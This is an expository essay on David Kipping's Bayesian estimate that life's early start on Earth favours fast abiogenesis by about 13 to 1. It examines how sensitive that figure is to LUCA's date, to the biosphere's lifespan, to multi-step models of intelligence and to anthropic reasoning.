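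**Slow abiogenesis and slow intelligence.** If both events are very rare, no moment in the window is more likely than any other, so the point is equally likely to be anywhere in the triangle. The observations confine it to a small square. Life began before its first evidence, so x is between 0 and tL. Observers arrived at tL + tI, so y is between tI (if life began just before the first evidence) and tI + tL (if life began immediately). The square has sides of length tL, and the probability of the data is its share of the triangle:

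tL² / (T²/2) = 2 tL² / T²

**Fast abiogenesis and slow intelligence.** Now x is practically zero, so the point lies on the left-hand side of the triangle, a line of length T, and is equally likely to be anywhere along it. The observations pick out a stretch of length tL, so the probability of the data is tL/T. (The supplement to Kipping's 2020 paper prints twice this value, evidently by mistake, because his published odds follow only from tL/T.)

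Dividing the second probability by the first gives

odds for fast abiogenesis = T / (2 tL)

If LUCA, the last universal common ancestor of all known life, lived 4.2 Gya, then tL is 0.204 Gyr. The data have a probability of 3.85% if abiogenesis is fast and 0.296% if it is slow, a ratio of 13.0. Both probabilities are small because intelligence could have appeared at many other times, but this lowers both by almost the same factor.

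The formula needs a correction when T is short. The top right corner of the square is at x + y = 2tL + tI, and if this exceeds T, the corner sticks out of the triangle. The part outside is itself a small right-angled triangle, with two sides of length c = 2tL + tI − T, so the area to use for slow abiogenesis is tL² − c²/2. The odds become

T tL / (2 tL² − c²)

which is the second line of Kipping's formula in a tidier form. For LUCA the correction applies only if T is below 4.608 Gyr.

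### Why slow intelligence gives the minimum

The derivation assumed that intelligence is slow to evolve. If it is faster, the odds for fast abiogenesis go up. Dividing the two limiting probabilities in Kipping's supplement gives the odds for any rate of intelligence, λI, as long as the square fits inside the triangle:

odds = (T / tL) × [1 / (1 − e^(−λI T)) − 1 / (λI T)]

The term in square brackets rises steadily from 1/2, when intelligence evolves very slowly, towards 1, when it evolves very quickly, so the odds for LUCA are between 13 and 26. They are 15 if intelligence typically takes the whole window to evolve, and 21 if it typically takes 1 Gyr.

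The reason is the selection effect. If observers evolve quickly, they can arise even if life begins at almost any point in the window, so slow abiogenesis would have only a tL/T chance of happening as early as it did. If observers evolve slowly, planets where life began late mostly run out of time, so planets with observers tend to be ones where life began early. This doubles the chance of an early start under slow abiogenesis and so halves the odds in favor of fast abiogenesis. The selection effect can't reduce the odds further in this model, but it would if intelligence needed several unlikely steps in a row.

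Since nobody knows λI, Kipping also averaged over it, using two priors on the fraction of re-runs of Earth's history in which intelligence would appear. One treats every fraction as equally likely, and the other, the Jeffreys prior, gives extra weight to values near 0 and 1.

| Earliest life | Minimum odds | Averaged, Jeffreys prior | Averaged, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 Gya | 8.73 | 9.54 | 9.65 |
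| 3.465 Gya | 2.83 | 3.11 | 3.14 |

The averages exceed the minimum, as they must when both hypotheses share the prior, but only by about 10%. Observers took more than 4 Gyr to appear on Earth, which makes it implausible that intelligence evolves quickly. Kipping found that the data favour very slow evolution of intelligence over the average of all possible rates by about 3 to 2. The very slow case, which gives the minimum, is therefore plausible, and quoting the minimum instead of an average makes little difference.

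### The odds for each date

The only thing that changed between Kipping's two papers was the evidence for when life began. The odds below all use T = 5.304.

| Evidence | Date | tL (Gyr) | Minimum odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microfossils, western Australia | 3.465 Gya | 0.939 | 2.8 |
| Stromatolites (layered structures built by microbes), Greenland | 3.7 Gya | 0.70 | 3.8 |
| Carbon inside a zircon crystal | 4.1 Gya | 0.304 | 8.7 |
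| LUCA, dated from genes | 4.2 Gya | 0.204 | 13.0 |

The third value rounds to 8.72. The published 8.73 matches a T of 5.308, and the 2020 paper once gives the age of the oceans as 4.408 instead of 4.404.

Moving the first evidence of life from 3.7 to 4.1 Gya adds 5 to the odds. Moving it another 0.1 Gyr adds 4 more, because tL is in the denominator and is already small. The result is therefore sensitive to the date of LUCA, which Moody and colleagues estimated in 2024 by comparing genes that had duplicated before LUCA lived. LUCA descended from earlier organisms, so life must have begun before it, and tL in the formula is therefore the latest possible start.

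Kipping also considered whether life began on Mars and then travelled to Earth. Mars is smaller and would have cooled faster, so it could have had oceans by 4.50 Gya. That makes tL 0.30 and T 5.40, and the odds drop to 9.0, or 10.5 if the biosphere lasts another 1.8 Gyr.

### When the lifespan of the biosphere is unknown

T is the hardest number in the formula to estimate because it depends on the climate a billion years from now. As the Sun brightens, Earth warms, and warmer rain dissolves silicate rocks faster, which removes carbon dioxide from the air. Most studies since the 1980s have concluded that plants will run out of carbon dioxide in about 1 Gyr.

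Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, argue that rock weathering depends less on temperature than those studies assumed. In their model, the fall in carbon dioxide slows and then temporarily reverses, because dying plants no longer help to break down rock. Plants survive for 1.6 to 1.86 Gyr, until heat kills them. Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, used a three-dimensional climate model and found lifespans from 1.35 to 1.87 Gyr, depending on how strongly weathering responds to warming and how much heat and how little carbon dioxide plants can tolerate. *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (2025) finds that a lifespan of at least 1 Gyr is still likely, but that there is a significant chance of an earlier end if volcanic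 emissions fluctuate as much as they have over the past billion years.

A longer future makes an early start more impressive, since life then had more time in which it could have begun late. Kipping gets 15.2 for another 1.8 Gyr. He also asked how low the odds could go for any T, and found the lowest point by differentiating the formula:

T = √(tI² + 4 tI tL + 2 tL²)

For LUCA this is 4.60 Gyr, about 0.2 Gyr from now, where the odds are 11.3. "Minimum" therefore has two senses in his paper. The formula gives the smallest odds across all speeds at which intelligence could emerge, and 11.3 is the smallest value of the formula across all lifespans.

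| Time left for plants (Gyr) | T (Gyr) | Kipping's formula | Formula without the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.404 | 21.6 | 10.8 |
| 0.1 | 4.504 | 12.7 | 11.0 |
| 0.2 | 4.604 | 11.3 | 11.3 |
| 0.5 | 4.904 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 0.9 | 5.304 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| 1.35 | 5.754 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| 1.8 | 6.204 | 15.2 | 15.2 |

The sharp rise at the top of the third column comes from the way Kipping describes the data. His square includes histories in which observers arrive up to 0.2 Gyr before or after today. As T gets close to the present, the later arrivals no longer fit inside the window, which makes the data less probable if abiogenesis is slow and so raises the odds. But we know that observers didn't arrive later than today. If we keep only the histories in which they arrive exactly now, the square shrinks to its diagonal, all of which lies within the window. The odds are then T/(2tL) for every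 T, without any correction. The lowest possible value becomes 10.8, for a biosphere that is about to end, so the odds still exceed 10 for every lifespan, but by a smaller margin.

Kipping then relaxed the assumption that humans were the first observers. An industrial civilisation in the Carboniferous period, 350 million years ago, might have left no trace we would recognise today. Placing the first observers then shortens tI to 3.85 Gyr, and the minimum odds ratio over T falls to 10.4. For a civilisation in the Cambrian, 535 million years ago, he reports 10.0. The value before rounding is 9.97, just below the threshold.

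Neither of these minimums can apply to Earth, because they occur at T = 4.25 and T = 4.06, which would mean the biosphere ended about 160 or 340 million years ago. If T must be at least 4.404, the lowest odds are 10.8 in both cases. An earlier civilisation therefore weakens the result less than Kipping's figures suggest.

### Averaging over the lifespan

T is a nuisance parameter, so we can also average over it. Kipping calculated the odds separately for each T, so the averages below extend his model and don't appear in his papers. Suppose that the biosphere is equally likely to last another 0.9 or 1.8 Gyr, which makes T either 5.304 or 6.204.

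The simplest approach is to give both hypotheses these equal weights. The average probability of the data is 0.0357 for fast abiogenesis and 0.00256 for slow abiogenesis, so the odds are 13.9. This is between 13.0 and 15.2, as the averaging theorem requires.

But equal weights may be wrong for a planet that we already know has observers, because a longer window gives them more chances to appear. The probability that observers appear is proportional to T if abiogenesis is fast, because they need one rare event, and to T² if it is slow, because they need two. Knowing that Earth has observers raises the weight on the longer lifespan from 50% to 54% under fast abiogenesis and to 58% under slow abiogenesis. The hypotheses then have different priors on T, in which case a minimum odds ratio can fail.

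A proper calculation of the odds starts with the probability of getting both observers and the right dates. Let λL and λI be the rates of the two rare events, and let E[ ] be an average over the original prior on T.

- If abiogenesis is fast, the probability of observers with the right dates is λI tL, whatever T is. The probability of observers at any date is λI E[T]. The first divided by the second is tL/E[T].
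- If abiogenesis is slow, the two probabilities are λL λI tL² and λL λI E[T²]/2. Dividing gives 2tL²/E[T²].

The rates cancel in both cases, and the odds are

E[T²] / (2 tL E[T])

Here E[T] is 5.754 and E[T²] is 33.31, so the odds are 33.31 / (0.408 × 5.754) = 14.2.

The minimum holds despite the unequal weights. E[T²]/E[T] equals the average of T plus its variance divided by its average, so uncertainty about T can only raise the odds above their value at the average lifespan. The same is true for windows short enough to need the correction, because the part of the square that fits inside the triangle is never larger on average than it is at the average T. The odds are therefore at least 11.3 for any prior over lifespans of at least 4.404 Gyr, or at least 10.8 if we use the exact date of our arrival.

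Whether 13.9 or 14.2 is the better answer depends on what the uncertainty in T means. If habitable lifespans vary from planet to planet, observers will tend to find themselves on the longer-lived planets, and 14.2 is right. If all Earth-like planets have the same unknown lifespan, our existence is much weaker evidence about it. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) splits the probability of our observations into three factors: that any observers exist anywhere, that we find ourselves at the present date, and that life began when it did. Kipping's analysis covers the second and third. The first is 1 − e^(−NλT), where N is the number of habitable planets and λ is the rate of abiogenesis. With a million planets, this factor is almost exactly 1 unless life is so rare that the whole universe would probably be empty, so it barely changes the weights on T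 and the answer stays at 13.9.

Brewer and colleagues also explain why the analysis shouldn't simply count the existence of observers on Earth as further evidence for fast abiogenesis. Without dividing by the probability of observers, the odds in the calculation above would be 1/(λL tL). If life took 1,000 Gyr to start on average, the odds would be 4,900 to 1, and they would grow without limit as life got rarer. This reasoning would let someone who knew only that they existed conclude that the galaxy is full of life. Their approach also treats the reasoner as one of all the observers who might have been doing the reasoning. This adds a factor that shrinks as the number of observers grows, which cancels nearly all of the advantage for fast abiogenesis.

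Most people would spread their uncertainty about T over more than two values. If the remaining lifespan is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1.86 Gyr, the full range that Graham and colleagues found across their weathering models, the formula gives 13.8.

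## How well the 13:1 result holds up

Kipping's odds are very sensitive to the date of LUCA, and that date is uncertain.

### The date of LUCA

There is no rock or fossil record of LUCA, so Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues (2024), in *The nature of the last universal common ancestor*, estimated its age with a molecular clock, which converts differences between related proteins into time. Clocks are least reliable at the root of a family tree, and LUCA is the root of a tree of all living things. The team therefore used five pairs of genes that had duplicated before LUCA lived. In a tree built from such a pair, the root is the duplication, and LUCA appears twice further down, once on each side. The two appearances must have the same age, and a fossil that dates a branching point on one side also dates the matching branching point on the other.

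The clock was calibrated with 13 dates from fossils and geology. The oldest age allowed was about 4.51 Gya, when the Moon-forming impact would have sterilised the planet. Two versions of the clock, which make different assumptions about how mutation rates vary between lineages, put LUCA at 4.09 to 4.32 Gya and 4.18 to 4.33 Gya.

| LUCA's date (Gya) | Where the date comes from | Odds for fast abiogenesis |
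|---|---|---|
| 4.33 | Top of the 95% interval | 36 |
| 4.20 | Central estimate | 13.0 |
| 4.14 | | 10.0 |
| 4.09 | Bottom of the 95% interval | 8.4 |
| 3.94 | Bottom of Moody and colleagues' widest range | 5.7 |

Kipping gives the odds as 13.0 (+5.4, −3.1), meaning there is a 68% chance that the true value lies between 9.9 and 18.4. There is therefore roughly a one-in-six chance that the odds would be below 10 if LUCA's age were known exactly. Averaging over the uncertainty in the age also lowers the odds a little, to about 12 if the age has a standard error of 0.06 Gyr and the probability of the data is averaged separately under each hypothesis.

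The claim that the odds exceed 10 for every lifespan of the biosphere has an even smaller margin. It fails under Kipping's formula if LUCA lived after about 4.17 Gya, 30 million years later than the central estimate.

The date also depends on whether the analysis allows LUCA to be older than the Late Heavy Bombardment, a burst of impacts 3.7 to 3.9 Gya. Some earlier studies ruled this out because early life supposedly couldn't have survived the impacts. Moody and colleagues dropped that limit because planetary scientists now question how severe the bombardment was, and whether it happened at all. With the limit, the odds could not exceed 5.3:1.

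Goldman and Becerra (2024), in *A New View of the Last Universal Common Ancestor*, praise the study but call dating any ancestor this old a complex and uncertain problem. Mutation rates vary over time and between lineages. Proteins similar enough to compare after 4 billion years have also been under strong pressure not to change, which makes it harder to infer time from mutations. Goldman and Becerra add that the date, if correct, leaves only 100 to 200 million years for evolution to get from first life to LUCA, which Moody and colleagues think had about 2,600 proteins, as many as some modern bacteria. If the date is right, life probably began well before LUCA and the true odds are above 13:1. But the short time available is also a reason to doubt the date.

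Douglas, Bouckaert and colleagues (2025) raise a more specific challenge in *Reduced Amino Acid Substitution Matrices Find Traces of Ancient Coding Alphabets*. Living things build proteins from 20 standard amino acids, but early life probably used fewer. Each addition would have caused a burst of changes across many proteins, which a clock that assumes 20 amino acids throughout treats as a long stretch of time. In 50 simulated data sets where the number of amino acids had grown from 19 to 20, the standard method overestimated the age of the tree by 21% on average.

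The criticism is directly relevant to LUCA's date because two of Moody and colleagues' five gene pairs make enzymes from the family Douglas and colleagues studied, which attach amino acids during protein building. But the correction was small on real enzymes. Of seven versions of the new model, four brought the root of the tree 0.3% to 3.7% closer to the age of the Earth, two moved it further away, and one made no significant difference. Douglas and colleagues offer no new date for LUCA, and Moody and colleagues got compatible dates when they left out each gene in turn. But an overestimate of only 1.5% in LUCA's age would lower the odds to 10:1.

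Boden, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Abiotic sources of fixed nitrogen sustained early ecosystems*, estimated an older age for LUCA, 4.38 to 4.39 Gya. Taken literally, that date gives odds between 110 and 190, which Jeffreys would have called decisive. However, they had set the maximum age of life at 4.40 Gya, when the first evidence of liquid water appears, and all three clocks gave dates very close to that limit, so the limit probably determined the result. When Douglas and colleagues removed the limit on the root of their trees, the standard method showed the same tendency, implying that life began at least 3 billion years before the Earth formed.

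Geology is little help in choosing between these dates. Westall (2025) notes in *What the earliest evidence for life tells us about the early evolution* that no record remains of the environment in which life emerged. Oxygen-producing photosynthesis left traces in rock, and some molecular clocks date it to 3.5 to 3.2 Gya, while most of the geological evidence points to 3.2 to 2.8 Gya. If molecular clocks also overestimate LUCA's age by a few hundred million years, the odds are closer to the 3.8:1 that Kipping gets from fossils.

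### Life from elsewhere

If life began on Mars, which may have had oceans earlier than Earth, the odds are 9.0 with the same end date for plants. A reader unsure whether life began on Earth or Mars can average over the two planets. If both hypotheses give Mars the same probability, the odds stay above 10 unless that probability is at least 59%.

Kipping uses a short calculation to dismiss the idea that life came from another star system. Astronomers' estimates of the number of interstellar objects imply that one hits Earth about every 200 million years. LUCA appeared within about 200 million years of the first oceans, so nearly every such object would have to carry life.

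### Rates between the two extremes

Kipping's odds avoid a prior over the rate of abiogenesis by comparing only two extremes, but his 2020 likelihood function also covers the rates in between. When intelligence evolves slowly, which is the case that gives the minimum odds, the probability of the data at a rate λ is

P(D | λ) = λ tL (1 − e^(−λ tL)) / (λT − 1 + e^(−λT))

Here tL is the time from the first oceans to LUCA and T is the lifespan of the biosphere. The table applies this function to LUCA's date. These odds follow from Kipping's model but don't appear in his papers.

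| Rate (per Gyr) | Typical wait for life | Chance that life starts within 5.3 Gyr | Odds for the fast extreme over this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 Gyr | 100% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1 Gyr | 99.5% | 4.4 |
| 0.17 | 5.9 Gyr | 59% | 10.0 |
| 0.1 | 10 Gyr | 41% | 11.1 |
| 0.01 | 100 Gyr | 5% | 12.8 |

The Bayes factor exceeds 10 only against rates so slow that life would typically take longer to start than Earth stays habitable. The odds against a rate at which life typically takes a billion years to start are 4.4:1, which is too low to count as "strong" evidence on any common scale.

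In *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, Kipping defends the comparison by arguing that life arises on nearly all Earth-like planets or on hardly any. That argument is about the share of planets on which life ever starts, but his hypotheses are about how quickly it starts. At a rate of one per Gyr, life starts on 99.5% of planets, so it can be very common without starting quickly.

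The Jeffreys prior that Kipping recommends for the share of planets where life starts practically rules out Kipping's fast hypothesis before any data are considered. The prior does put extra weight on shares near 0% and 100%. But a typical wait shorter than LUCA's 0.204 Gyr would mean that life fails to start on fewer than about one planet in 200 billion, and the prior gives shares that close to 100% a probability of about one in 700,000.

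Such a person could instead ask whether life would start in more or fewer than half of all re-runs of Earth's history. The Jeffreys prior makes the two equally likely beforehand. If intelligence evolves slowly, averaging the likelihood function over each half gives a Bayes factor of about 1.8 for "more than half", which raises its probability from 50% to 64%. The data and the model are the same as in the 13:1 result, and the Bayes factor is much smaller only because each hypothesis now includes the rates its supporters might actually believe.

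### Someone who spreads belief over many slow rates

Comparing extremes is easier to justify if the rate of abiogenesis could be of almost any order of magnitude, because then few of the plausible rates are near one per Gyr. Spiegel and Turner preferred a prior of this kind. The table uses Kipping's likelihood function and gives every power of ten equal weight, from a slowest allowed rate up to 1,000 per Gyr. The hypothesis is that life typically starts within a billion years.

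| Slowest rate allowed (per Gyr) | Probability before the data | Bayes factor | Probability after the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−3 | 50% | 8.6 | 90% |
| 10^−22 | 12% | 10.5 | 59% |
| 10^−100 | 3% | 10.8 | 24% |

As the range widens, the Bayes factor climbs past 10, but the prior probability that life starts quickly gets smaller, because most of the extra rates are slow. The priors that make Kipping's two-way comparison accurate are therefore weighted heavily against a quick start. A prior as wide as the one in the last row is not absurd. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (Baak and Snoek, 2026) reproduced a published estimate of the number of civilisations in the Galaxy in which uncertainty about the origin of life alone gave values below 10^−100.

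Spiegel and Turner found the same sensitivity to the prior. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) describes Kipping's analysis as narrowing their uncertainty without removing it, which seems fair. The new date makes the evidence stronger than it was in 2011, but still too weak to settle a disagreement between people whose prior odds differ by a factor of a thousand.

### Constant rates and single steps

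The model also assumes that abiogenesis occurs at a constant rate until life appears. Earth's environment has changed enormously, but Kipping replies that life caused much of that change, and that any change in the rate after life first appeared is irrelevant.

Some changes would have happened on a lifeless Earth too. Moody and colleagues note that hydrogen, which may have fed early organisms, could have flowed several times faster when the planet's interior was hotter. Boden and colleagues list meteorite impacts among the early sources of usable nitrogen, and large impacts became rarer. If the right chemistry existed only for a while, life had to begin early or not at all, so an early start is much weaker evidence that life begins easily.

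Kipping's triangle of possible histories shows how much weaker. Suppose that abiogenesis was possible only during the first W billion years. Slow abiogenesis then spreads its probability over a strip of the triangle with width W, instead of the whole triangle, and the odds become

(W − W²/2T) / tL

The odds are 2.3:1 if the opportunity lasted 0.5 Gyr and 4.4:1 if it lasted 1 Gyr, and they reach 10:1 only if it lasted about 2.8 Gyr. Setting W equal to T gives the original 13:1. So the result reaches the 10:1 threshold only if an Earth without life would have stayed capable of producing it until about 1.6 Gya, and nobody knows whether it would have.

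Kipping's model also simplifies the evolution of intelligence to one rare event. Carter and Snyder-Beattie's team think it took several, such as the origin of complex cells. Each additional slow step after abiogenesis takes time, so observers would have to come from planets where life began earlier. That makes an early start less surprising, even if abiogenesis is slow.

If n slow steps follow abiogenesis and the last one happened at t = 4.404 Gyr, the times of slow steps are spread evenly over the window apart from their order. The odds are then

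[n/(n + 1)] × (T/t) / [1 − (1 − tL/t)^n]

The odds are 13.0 to 1 if intelligence needs one slow step to evolve, 8.9 if it needs two, 6.8 for three and 4.8 for five. Kipping's minimum holds however fast intelligence evolves, but only if it needs a single slow step. With two, the odds fall below the 10:1 threshold. This may be the most serious problem for the result, because someone who doubts that life starts easily is quite likely to believe in several slow steps.

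### Planets that die young

Kipping found his lowest odds across all lifespans, 11.3, by considering only lifespans long enough to include the present. That is reasonable for Earth, which has lasted until now. But his hypotheses are about Earth-like planets in general, some of which may have frozen or lost their oceans after a billion years.

The odds averaged over lifespans are E[T²]/(2 tL E[T]), where E[ ] averages over the prior on T. The formula stays the same when some lifespans are too short for us to have appeared, because our dates have zero probability on those planets under both hypotheses and the loss cancels. With LUCA's date, the odds fall below 10 once E[T²]/E[T] is less than 4.08 Gyr. For example, lifespans spread evenly from 0 to 5.304 Gyr give odds of 8.7. If every planet lasts either 1 Gyr or 5.304 Gyr, the odds fall below 10 only when more than two thirds are short-lived.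 This extension of Kipping's model, like the others, is not in his papers.

The reason is that our late arrival is itself evidence for slow abiogenesis. Two rare events in a row tend to finish later than one. Kipping's 13.0 is the product of two factors:

- Given that observers appeared at 4.404 Gyr, an early start to life favours fast abiogenesis by 21.6 to 1.
- The fact that they appeared as late as 4.404 Gyr, in a window of 5.304 Gyr, favours slow abiogenesis by 1.66 to 1.

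If most planets stay habitable for less time than Earth has, our arrival looks later still by comparison, and the second factor grows.

This objection works only if lifespans differ from planet to planet. If all Earth-like planets share one unknown lifespan, our existence rules out the short values under both hypotheses, and the odds stay above 10.8. Defining an "Earth analog" as a planet that stays habitable for at least 4.4 Gyr also removes the objection, but the conclusion then covers fewer planets.

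### Whether our existence is evidence

Everything so far uses the dates when life and intelligence appeared. People also dispute whether the existence of life on Earth is by itself evidence that life starts easily.

Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that the existence of life on Earth isn't evidence about whether abiogenesis is easy or hard. Anyone who asks the question will find life on their own planet, so the observation has a probability of 1 under both hypotheses. The Bayes factor is therefore 1, and the prior odds don't change.

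Whitmire (2022), in *Abiogenesis*, replies that this confuses the probability of an event with our knowledge that it happened. If a coin has landed heads three times, the probability that it did so is now 1, since nobody doubts it. But to test whether the coin is fair, we use the probability before the flips, which is 1/8 for a fair coin and 1 for a coin with two heads. Philosophers call this difficulty the problem of old evidence. Whitmire wants to treat life on Earth the same way and ask how likely it was before it began.

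His closest analogy is his own conception. Suppose a couple has an 85% chance of conceiving in a year without contraception and a 1% chance with it. If his parents were equally likely beforehand to have used contraception or not, his existence makes it 99% probable that they didn't.

*The Abiogenesis Timescale* turns this into a Bayes factor. The time abiogenesis takes depends on chemistry, and the time a planet stays habitable depends mainly on its star. There is no reason for two unrelated timescales to be similar, so one is probably much longer than the other. As a check, the paper compares the half-lives of about 3,000 radioactive nuclides with Earth's orbital period and finds only 38 within a factor of ten of it. If abiogenesis is much faster than the habitable period, life on Earth was almost certain. If it is much slower, the chance was some small number ε, which the paper takes to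 be below 1/10. The Bayes factor in favor of fast abiogenesis is 1/ε, which exceeds 10.

The 10 here comes from the assumption about ε. Whitmire takes "much slower" to mean slower by at least a factor of ten. If he had required a factor of a million, the Bayes factor would have been a million. His threshold follows from how he defined the term, not from a measurement, so its match with Jeffreys's boundary for strong evidence gives it no extra support.

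The conception analogy also doesn't match the abiogenesis question, because easy and hard abiogenesis are hypotheses about all Earth-like planets at once. The analogy is right for a town where half the couples use contraception, since about 99% of the babies born there in a year will have parents who don't. A closer analogy is a child trying to work out whether it lives in a town where every couple uses contraception or in one where none does. Both towns have children, unless the first is so small that it would probably have none, so a child who knows only that it exists can't tell much about which town it is in.

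Some philosophers would disagree, because the second town has 85 times as many children and so offers 85 times as many chances of being one of them. This reasoning is called the Self-Indication Assumption. Whitmire mentions it in *The Abiogenesis Timescale* as a possible further argument for easy abiogenesis but concedes that it is controversial.

Brewer and colleagues consider someone who knows nothing about astronomy and gives every order of magnitude equal weight, both for the chance that life arises on a planet and for the chance that it then leads to observers. If this person treats their own existence as evidence in Whitmire's way, they become 99.9% sure that life arises on more than one suitable planet in a thousand. Few people would accept that anyone could learn this without looking at the sky. Adding Brewer and colleagues' factor for the number of observers cancels nearly all of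 this effect, and the person's existence then counts as evidence only against rates so low that the universe would probably contain no observers.

Baak and Snoek accept Whitmire's objection to Carter but reach almost the same conclusion. They calculate the probability that at least one technological civilisation exists in the observable universe. If the expected number is n, this probability is 1 − e^(−n), and keeping it above 5% requires n to be at least 0.051. Brewer and colleagues' probability that anyone exists has the same form. Whitmire gets a much stronger result because he considers only one planet, chosen because it has life. The experiment should cover every planet, since nobody could have reported from a lifeless one, and our existence then rules out very little.

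### Two readings of the early start

Brewer and colleagues also analyse the dates and conclude that they don't rule out pessimistic rates. Their model has one random event, the origin of life, and assumes that every planet with life produces the same number of observers. They treat life's start date as known to be exactly 0.5 Gyr after Earth formed. The probability of that date is highest when life typically takes 0.5 Gyr to start. As the rate falls, this probability levels off above zero, as it does in Kipping's model.

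If tL is the exact date life began, the odds favoring the best rate over very slow ones are T/(e × tL), where e is about 2.72. The odds are 7.4 if the window T is the Sun's lifetime of about 10 Gyr, and 9.6 with Kipping's window and LUCA's date. Kipping's 13 differs from 9.6 for two reasons. Brewer and colleagues leave out the slow evolution of intelligence, and this omission doubles the odds. They also treat the start as a known date instead of a latest possible date, which divides the odds by 2.72. Kipping's treatment of the date is more accurate because LUCA must have had ancestors.

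The larger disagreement is about what to report. Brewer and colleagues estimate the rate itself instead of comparing models, so they ask whether low rates keep a reasonable share of the probability. Low rates do after evidence of about 10:1, if the prior gave them enough probability. Kipping reports how far the data shift the odds between two hypotheses. Both can be right, because the data can be strong evidence for fast life while slow life remains quite possible.

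Brewer and colleagues' existence factor also makes the result less dependent on the prior. Spiegel and Turner had to choose a lowest rate, and the third row of the table above shows how much that choice can matter. The existence factor removes rates at which the universe would be empty, so extending the range further down has no effect. The probability that life typically starts within a billion years is then about 81% with a million habitable planets and 58% with 10^22. If the universe is infinite, the factor is always 1 and the result again depends on the lowest rate chosen.

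### How common life is

Kipping notes that a fast start to life on Earth would not show that life is common, because the conditions on the early Earth may be extremely rare. The 13:1 result concerns what would happen if Earth's history were re-run. Estimating the number of inhabited planets from it would require knowing how many planets have had oceans, land, an atmosphere and a stable climate like ours, and his analysis has no data on that.

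Doubts about the 13:1 result aren't evidence that life is rare, because even if life typically takes a billion years to start, it will still appear on almost every planet that stays habitable as long as Earth.

Our existence on its own is even weaker evidence. Baak and Snoek's limit is on the expected number of civilisations in the whole observable universe, which has about 2 × 10^22 stars. Applying it cuts the share of their prior in which fewer than one civilisation is expected from 26% to 2.4% for the observable universe, but only from 48% to 32% for the Galaxy.
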